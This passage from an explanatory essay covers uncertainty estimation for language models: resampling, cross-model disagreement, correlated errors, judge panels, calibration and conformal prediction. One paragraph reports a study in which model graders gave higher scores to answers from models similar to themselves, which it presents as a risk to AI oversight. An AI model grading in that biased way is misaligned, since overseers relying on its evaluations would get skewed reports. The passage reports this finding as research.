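The order of multiple-choice options also affects a model's answers. Khan and T's experiment with two small models had shown that moving the options by one place could expose a confident error. Ding ran each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. In some cases, then, repeated runs in a single order agreed partly because of an option's position rather than its content.

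Rewording a prompt is like varying the variogram ranges within one geological concept. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will probably give that date however the question is worded. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to treat consistency across prompts as proof of accuracy.

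### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers tested repetition and rewording together in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 136 families of four simple questions each, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Questions in a family differ in details such as names, word order or layout, and sometimes in the right answer. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

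The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The estimates for the five models averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. It got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families. If its errors had occurred at random, that figure would have been only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but nearly all of them recurred on the same questions. The chance of at least one right answer in four tries was 97.9%, hardly better than with a single try. At a lower reasoning setting, accuracy on single tries fell to 94.9%, but the figure for four tries was still 97.9%. Extra reasoning seems to have removed most of the errors that resampling could have exposed and almost none of the others.

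Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Small changes to a question exposed many of the repeated errors. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answers had them on only one of the four versions of the question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined.

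However, Kelly and colleagues knew the correct answers. A user who got different replies to two versions of a question wouldn't necessarily know that either was wrong, because some changes alter the correct answer. The error rates also don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions in the final set right on one try.

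### Which errors repeated runs reveal

Whether resampling exposes an error depends mainly on how often the model gives the same wrong answer. If it gives one particular wrong answer with probability q, the chance that ten runs all give it is q¹⁰. This is 0.1% when q is 0.5, 35% when q is 0.9 and 90% when q is 0.99. Ten runs will therefore almost always reveal that a model is guessing between several plausible dates, but they will usually fail to expose a wrong answer that the model gives 99% of the time.

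Repeated sampling may also reveal slips in carrying out a procedure, because a slip in one run may not recur in the next. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model failed at a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the reply contained the right result in its working but ended with a different answer.

Resampling is poor at finding errors that a model makes every time it gets the same prompt. These include misconceptions from the training data, a preference for answer options in certain positions, and many misreadings of a question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Rewording the prompt can expose some of these errors, but detecting a false belief that persists through every rewording requires evidence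 from outside the model. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes one possible check, comparing the answer with those of other companies' models.

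## Disagreement between different language models

A model from another developer might supply a second geological concept, which resampling does not. Each developer chooses its own training text, network design and later training, so a second model may not have learned the first one's mistakes. But both models learn to predict the next token, probably from overlapping collections of text, so they may be more like two teams of geologists who trained at the same university and are studying the same seismic image.

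### Comparing answers from several developers

The method that MIT EECS describes comes from Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. It samples a few answers from the model under test, the target, and a few from comparison models of similar size. It then scores how similar the answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and calculates three quantities:

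self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the target's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and the comparison models' answers

cross-model term = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose the target always answers that the minor composer died in 1874. One of four comparison models always agrees, and the other three always give other years. The target's self-disagreement is 0, but the total uncertainty is 0.75. If all four agreed, the total would be 0, even if the composer had died in 1876. Hamidieh and colleagues present the total as the sum of the other two terms, but self-disagreement cancels out, so the total only compares models with each other.

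The experiments covered five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including trivia, translation, summaries and mathematics. They used two answers from each of the five models instead of ten from one, so the number of samples stayed the same. On every task, total uncertainty identified wrong answers better on average than self-disagreement did. The AUROC rose most, by 0.15, on questions that require facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, the cross-model term was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so it detected some of the errors that resampling misses.

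The method also helped with two larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still not much better than guessing. Hamidieh told MIT EECS that the team had tried many complex ways of choosing comparison models, but simply taking models from different companies worked best.

The gains were small on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to correct answers that take different forms and so look like disagreement. Summarization has the same problem, because a text can have many good summaries. The models may also share some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and would then agree on wrong answers.

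Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model more cheaply. It reads the first model's answer without writing one of its own, and the warning score is

cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the answer's tokens)

where p is the probability that the second model gives each token. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 2, and a probability of 0.01 gives 100.

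In 15 pairings of small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The second model did not have to be much better than the first. With OLMo-7B as the first model and Qwen-7B, a model of about the same size from another developer, as the second, the score's AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing.

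On trivia questions, a more accurate second model did help. In the pairing of Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which were almost equally accurate, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models lacking the same knowledge. They did not test second models less accurate than the first.

### How often models make the same mistake

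*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counts how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
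| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same answer if they shared a developer and about 8 points more likely if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option in 99.9% of their joint errors. Neither company had announced a connection, so models with different brand names may still be the same model.

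The figures overstate how many false beliefs the models share, partly because they use random choice as the baseline, and people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake, and such errors account for more of the apparent mistakes as models improve. Shared errors also occur outside leaderboards. In a small check, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

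Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. With four options per question, they will also choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so chance alone gives 81.3% agreement. Their measure is

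similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ 0.187, or about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also asked nine models to grade free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Each grader gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

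### The arithmetic of false agreement

False agreement is the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. Their averages over many false claims are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is then

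covariance = FA − p₁p₂

A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. FA can never exceed the lower of the two error rates. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, the formula gives:

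| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

If the models' errors overlap fully, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so it adds no protection. The rate of false agreement can therefore differ by a factor of ten for the same two accuracy scores.

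### Fifteen models and the same claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured these quantities in 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came from five families: Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J. All judged the same claims from five datasets:

- Geometry of Truth, short factual statements
- TruthfulQA
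- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage
- RTE, which asks whether one text implies another
- IMDB, film reviews paired with a claim about whether they are favourable

This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

The researchers measured each model's judgement of a claim in two ways. The first was the model's output, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers inside the network. A probe might recover knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers, so two models' probes might be wrong about the same claim less often than their outputs.

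At their usual thresholds, two outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models answered "Yes" too often. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted each output's threshold until it accepted as many claims as the same model's probe.

| | Adjusted outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
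| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes did better almost entirely because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs. A second kind of probe gave similar results, with false agreement of 8.8%. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the outputs were not. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA and RTE.

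The share of false claims among those that both models accept matters more to a user. On RTE, BoolQ and IMDB, the typical pair's share ranged from 8% to 37% with adjusted outputs and from 5% to 22% with probes, depending on the dataset. On the simple statements in Geometry of Truth, it was below 3% with both methods. Half of the claims in this part of the study were false by design, so these shares would be lower in a collection of mostly true claims.

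Gorbett and colleagues then tested the usual advice to pair models from different families. With the probes in the table, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind of probe, false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing correlation modestly makes little difference.

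Some of the weaker models were the only members of their families in the study, so they appeared only in cross-family pairs. Even with these models excluded, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement by only about one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than checking who developed the models.

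Switching to another model family alters the errors, as a new geological concept would, but in these tests it altered them too little to be relied on. As on the Maria field, one has to measure the size of the change.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires known answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum without them, and they call this minimum the consistency floor. It uses pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error, even if nobody has checked which claim is false.

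Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A flip is consistent, so a consistency check can't distinguish it from a correct verdict.

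Counting the verdicts differently could not close this gap, because two models that both accept "larger" and reject "smaller" give the same verdicts whether they are both right or both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest minimum anyone can guarantee from such verdicts alone. The only guaranteed maximum is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

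The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on how the models err. It detected 71% to 98% between unadjusted outputs, because models that answer "Yes" too readily often give contradictory answers. After the adjustment, it detected 30% to 78%. For the main kind of probe on BoolQ, it detected only 5%, and in 73% of cases both probes had flipped the pair. These probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which made their answers consistent. Training models to avoid contradictions could therefore lower the floor without reducing their shared errors.

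The guarantee also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false, which could easily happen if a program writes them. The method can't test a historical date unless someone supplies a suitable opposite claim. Within these limits, the floor is an easy way to show that two models are not independent enough, but a floor near zero doesn't show that they are.

The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. The detector did no better with both models than with the more informative one alone. Probes trained simply to recognise truth scored higher, at 0.90, so better knowledge of the subject was more useful than any special sign of shared error.

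### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers often use a panel of models to judge other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

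The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's follows from the formula for correlated members:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli's figure is therefore correct. If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. Halving the correlation to about 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

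The formula describes the variation of an average, so it does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which Kohli measured separately. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best judge on 71.8%, whereas a simulated panel with independent errors was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a user would need known answers to find out which judge was best.

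All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of items. Unanimity was therefore informative, but far less so than if the nine votes had been independent. Under the simplest model of independent votes, the unanimous error rate would be about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was only a majority opinion. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. By comparison, Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three datasets.

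Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the panel's effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each family reduced it to 1.93, partly because this left fewer judges and partly because the best ones tended to fail on the same items. The most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

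### When every model is wrong

A vote, or a router that sends each question to one model, can only return an answer that some model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit on such methods. If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, then

highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

This is the co-failure ceiling. The correlations between pairs of models do not determine it, as two invented groups of three models show. Each group, made up of models A, B and C, answers four questions:

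| Question | Models wrong in group 1 | Models wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet at least one model is right on every question in group 1, while all the models in group 2 are wrong on a quarter of the questions. Group 1 has the higher ceiling but does worse by majority vote. If models that are wrong give the same answer, the vote is right on one question in group 1 and on three in group 2. A high ceiling is of little use without a way to tell which model is right.

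Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), all 67 were wrong. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Newer models may solve some of the 17 problems, and an automatic grader can reject a correct answer in an unusual form. But shared failures also exceeded the prediction on harder mathematics and on programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems.

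The models were more likely to all fail on the same question when it had no answer options. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, every model tested missed the same 10, or 12.7%. Guessing explains much of the difference. Even if only 20 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is 0.3%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it is on the ordinary questions people ask.

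Mixing models of unequal quality usually made the vote worse than the best model alone. When the models were similarly accurate, three different ones beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points, so variety can help when it doesn't require much less accurate models.

### What a second opinion is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why disagreement is usually more informative than agreement. A model has accepted 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. A second model checks them. It accepts 95% of the true ones and, because its errors are correlated with the first model's, 44% of the false ones. The 44% is the overlap given in the earlier table for a correlation of 0.26.

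| | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models accept | 855 | 44 | 4.9% |
| Second model rejects | 45 | 56 | 55% |

A disagreement raises the chance of error from 10% to 55%, which justifies a closer look. Agreement lowers it to 4.9%. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would accept only 10 of the false claims, and the chance of error after agreement would be 1.2%.

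Agreement is therefore some evidence that the models are right, and Kohli's unanimous verdicts were right far more often than the disputed ones. But in this example, someone who assumes the models' errors are independent will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four. Disagreement is good evidence that a claim needs checking, but not that it is false, since almost half of the disputed claims are true. It also doesn't show which model is wrong.

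### What might make models differ more

Training data are the most obvious source of variety between models, and the easiest way to vary them is to use models from different developers. Doing so makes the models' errors less correlated, but the studies by Kim et al., Kohli et al. and Gorbett et al. all found only a modest reduction. These studies compared finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of network design or later training. Models from different developers may also lose some of their variety if they are trained on text written by the same few models.

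Changing the training objective has had less success. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding disagreement, which brought almost no net benefit. There is more evidence that existing differences between models can help. When Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, the stronger model improved more if the two had initially made different mistakes.

Tools such as a search engine or a calculator could correct an error that every model shares, because they bring in information from outside the models. The experiments on judges and false agreement did not test this. Kohli's judges were given only the two sentences, and Gorbett and colleagues read a single word or the network's internal numbers. Models that use the same search engine might share its errors.

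The best-supported remedy is to check the answers in a way that is independent of the models. In Chen's programming test, the best single model solved 82.5% of the problems, but at least one of the 18 models solved 92.1%. Anyone with a sufficiently thorough set of tests could run all the programs and keep one that passes, even if the other 17 models gave different answers. The tests would also show when every program fails, which a vote can't. For the composer, a burial record would provide the independent check.

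## Testing and correcting uncertainty estimates against known answers

Learning what size of error a given spread implies requires collecting earlier forecasts with a similar spread and measuring how far they were from the outcomes. For example, Tangsali and colleagues stretched the spread of their car networks by a factor of about three, which they could only get from known values.

### Ranking and calibration

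An uncertainty estimate can be tested separately for ranking and calibration. Ranking is good if answers with higher uncertainty are more often wrong, which the AUROC measures. Calibration is good if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Some papers, such as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" to mean ranking.

Two invented systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

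| | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.16 |

System A ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it rates at 95% is right. System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help identify the 20 wrong answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It penalizes both faults, and B has a slightly lower, and therefore better, score here.

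A's fault is much easier to repair. Anyone who knows the answers to enough similar questions can check how often A's "95%" answers are correct and relabel them with that rate, which is called recalibration. Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, adjusts all the probabilities with a single number chosen on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work. But a correction that keeps the confidence scores in the same order can't change the AUROC, so it wouldn't help B.

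When uncertainty estimates do a poor job of ranking right answers above wrong ones, a model must withhold many right answers to reduce its error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for realistic factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. The loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

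Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. When a model states its confidence also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, before it worked out an answer and 0.791 afterwards.

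### Rank histograms and the continuous ranked probability score

Weather forecasters often test an ensemble with a rank histogram. For each past forecast, they sort the members' predictions from lowest to highest and note where the actual outcome falls. With nine members, the outcome can fall in ten places, which are below all the predictions, between any two neighbours, or above them all. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members, each place should receive about 10% of the outcomes, making the histogram roughly flat.

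A U-shaped histogram, with too many outcomes in the end places, usually means that the ensemble is too narrow. If the members and outcomes are normally distributed and the members' standard deviation is half what it should be, about 24% of outcomes fall below all nine members and another 24% above them. A dome-shaped histogram means that the ensemble is too wide, and a sloping one means that its centre is too high or too low. The Norwegian oil forecasts were also too narrow, because too many outcomes still fell beyond each end of the range after researchers removed the optimism.

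A U-shaped histogram can also appear when half of the forecasts are much too high and the other half much too low, because the opposite slopes of their histograms add up to a U. Widening every ensemble would then be the wrong remedy. Separate histograms for different kinds of case can help reveal these opposite biases.

A flat histogram doesn't mean that the forecasts are useful. An ensemble that gave every oil field the same historical range of outcomes could have one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also rewards forecasts for being close:

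CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose a narrow ensemble predicts 95 and 105, and a wide one predicts 60 and 140.

| Outcome | Narrow ensemble | Wide ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| 130 | 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 | 40 − 20 = 20 |

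The narrow ensemble scores far better if the outcome is 100 and worse if it is 130. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The score has the same units as the forecast and equals the absolute error for a single-value forecast, so a company can use it to compare a base case with an ensemble.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns known errors into a range with a guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a 90% target:

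1. Set aside 99 cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model.
2. Make a forecast for each case and record an error score, such as the distance between forecast and outcome.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 12.
4. For a new case, report the forecast plus or minus 12.

The reason for choosing the 90th is a simple argument about ranks. The new case also has an error score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new case is interchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The range contains the outcome if the score takes one of the lowest 90 places, so the chance is 90 in 100. In general, with N calibration cases and the k-th smallest score as the threshold, the coverage is

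k ÷ (N + 1)

Ties between scores can only raise it. The argument holds however good or bad the model is, and whether or not its errors are normally distributed, but a poor model gets a wide range.

The method also works with an ensemble. If the score is the error divided by the ensemble's spread, the threshold is the factor by which to multiply the spread, so cases where the ensemble's members disagree more get wider ranges.

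The guarantee holds on average over new cases like those used for calibration and over the random choice of calibration cases. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this marginal coverage. For any one set of 99 calibration cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each case or each kind of case. If 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard, ranges that contain every easy outcome and only half of the hard ones still have 90% coverage.

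The number of calibration cases also limits how high the target can be. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 cases, so guarantees for rare events are hard to obtain.

### An oil well that changed

In *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting*, Idris, Gholinezhad and colleagues (2025) applied the method to wells in two Norwegian fields, Volve and Norne. They trained a neural network on the first 80% of a well's history, used its errors on the remaining 20% to set a margin for 95% coverage, and then forecast daily oil production for the following 10 to 12 months.

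The range was meant to contain 95% of the measurements. It contained 92.6% on the Norne well but only 70.3% on one of the Volve wells. On that Volve well, it missed about six times as many measurements as it should have, although the paper describes the result as close to the target.

The guarantee didn't really apply to either well. A well's later days are not interchangeable with its earlier ones, because pressure falls, water arrives and engineers intervene. The inputs also changed, since the network learned from measured water rates but received values from a reservoir simulator for the forecast. On both wells the average error was about 50% larger in the forecast period than in the calibration period, yet coverage was maintained on one and fell sharply on the other. Even the good result for Norne is weak evidence, because consecutive days from one well are not independent, and hundreds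 of them amount to far fewer independent tests.

The stretched production curves from Pennsylvania, Alberta and British Columbia did better. Their correction came from other wells in the same datasets, and those wells resembled the test wells much more than a well's past resembles its future.

### Language-model answers: what the guarantee costs

A prose answer has no natural error range, such as "plus or minus 12", so researchers usually delete the doubtful parts instead. A program splits the answer into separate claims and gives each an uncertainty score. For every calibration answer, it finds the lowest score among the false claims. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 10th smallest of these scores. The program then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores above the threshold. By the same argument about ranks, there is a 90% chance that no false claim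 remains.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on texts about eight kinds of subject, with an 80% target. For Gemma-3 12B, a small open model, a single threshold gave 80% coverage on average, but only 65% for texts about artworks and 88% for those about films. They then trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, which brought coverage for all eight kinds to between 78% and 81%.

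Both versions deleted about 81% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per text on average. GPT-4o labelled which claims were true, so strictly speaking the guarantee applies to its labels. These labels mostly agreed with human judgements in a check of 40 claims.

Reasoning is harder to filter because a step is of little use without the steps it depends on. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, tested filtering on GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition mathematics problems, which averaged 7.3 claims each. An earlier method scored each claim mainly by how often it reappeared when the model solved the problem again. At a 97% coverage target, that method kept an average of 0.73 claims per problem. A scorer trained to keep as many true claims as possible kept 1.76, with coverage within half a percentage point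 of the target.

Even the better scorer deleted about three-quarters of the claims, although 81% of the solutions contained no errors. At targets of 98% and 99%, it deleted every claim. Repetition is a poor guide here because a correct solution can use a valid technique that the model rarely uses again. In one such solution, all 12 claims were correct, but at a 94% target the older method kept none of them and the trained scorer kept nine.

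An empty answer counts as a success in these tests because it contains nothing false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how often filtering left any content, and whether that content was enough to answer the question. They found that high targets often left answers with little or no useful content, so coverage figures for filtered answers mean little without these measures.

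Another option is to make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sampled 100 answers to each question and rewrote the most common answer so that it covered more of the alternatives. On two question sets, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. They also trained a model on these rewritings so that it could adjust a claim's precision on its own. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, the model kept only the year at medium confidence. At a higher confidence level, it wrote that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is too vague to be useful.

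### When the questions change

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a threshold set on one kind of question still works on another. The study used multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, setting the threshold on one subject and testing it on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The method returned a set of options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. For every one of 16 older open models, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half.

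Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was worst, but it made the sets of options somewhat larger. It requires a batch of the new questions, though not their answers. It also relies on similar questions producing similar errors. If a model is unexpectedly bad at the new subject, no weighting of the old questions can reveal it.

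Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the subject. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller open model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised it again but left many more answers empty, and in practice nobody would know how many to add.

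Irrelevant details in a question can change how reliable a model's confidence is. *Calibrated?* (2026) added a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where it had no bearing on the answer. With some combinations, the AUROC of one medical model's confidence fell by more than 3 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's improved. A hospital that calibrated the first model on questions without such details could not assume the calibration would hold for all its patients.

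Recalibration corrects the errors a system made on past cases, so it has to be redone when the subject, the users or the model changes.

### How soon the answers arrive

The sooner a team learns the outcomes, the more easily it can start again. The Norne field was discovered in 1991 and produced its first oil in November 1997. A forecast made in 1991 could not have been compared with four years of production until late 2001, and it would have supplied only one case. At that rate, most companies could not collect 99 calibration cases in a generation, which is why reference class forecasting borrows outcomes from other fields.

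When answers can be checked quickly and reliably, as with mathematics problems that have an answer key, AI developers can collect many test cases in minutes and recalibrate the uncertainty estimates for each new model.

Other AI tasks are more like the oil field. If a model recommends which drug to take into clinical trials, the result may take years. Checking a model's review of a long contract or an engineering design may take an expert several weeks. Some outcomes are never observed. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants doesn't find out which of them would have repaid, and a system that detects intruders has no record of those it misses.

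The guarantee from calibrating on tasks that are easy to check doesn't hold for tasks that are hard to check, because the questions change, much as they did in the test by Lin and colleagues. Tests that need no answer key can't provide that guarantee either. The consistency floor, for example, gives only a minimum for the errors that two models share.

Checking only the answers that a model marks as uncertain is no better, because it leaves the model's confident errors out of the calibration set. Where checking is slow but possible, a team would do better to record each prediction when the model makes it and have experts check a random sample, including answers that look safe. Ninety-nine expert reviews are expensive, but they are enough to calibrate a 90% range, provided the cases come from the work the model will do.

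## Rare failures with severe consequences

Ninety-nine expert reviews can be enough to calibrate a 90% range, but they provide almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million uses. If that failure could kill people or ruin a company, its probability may matter more than the quality of all the other answers.

### What a clean record establishes

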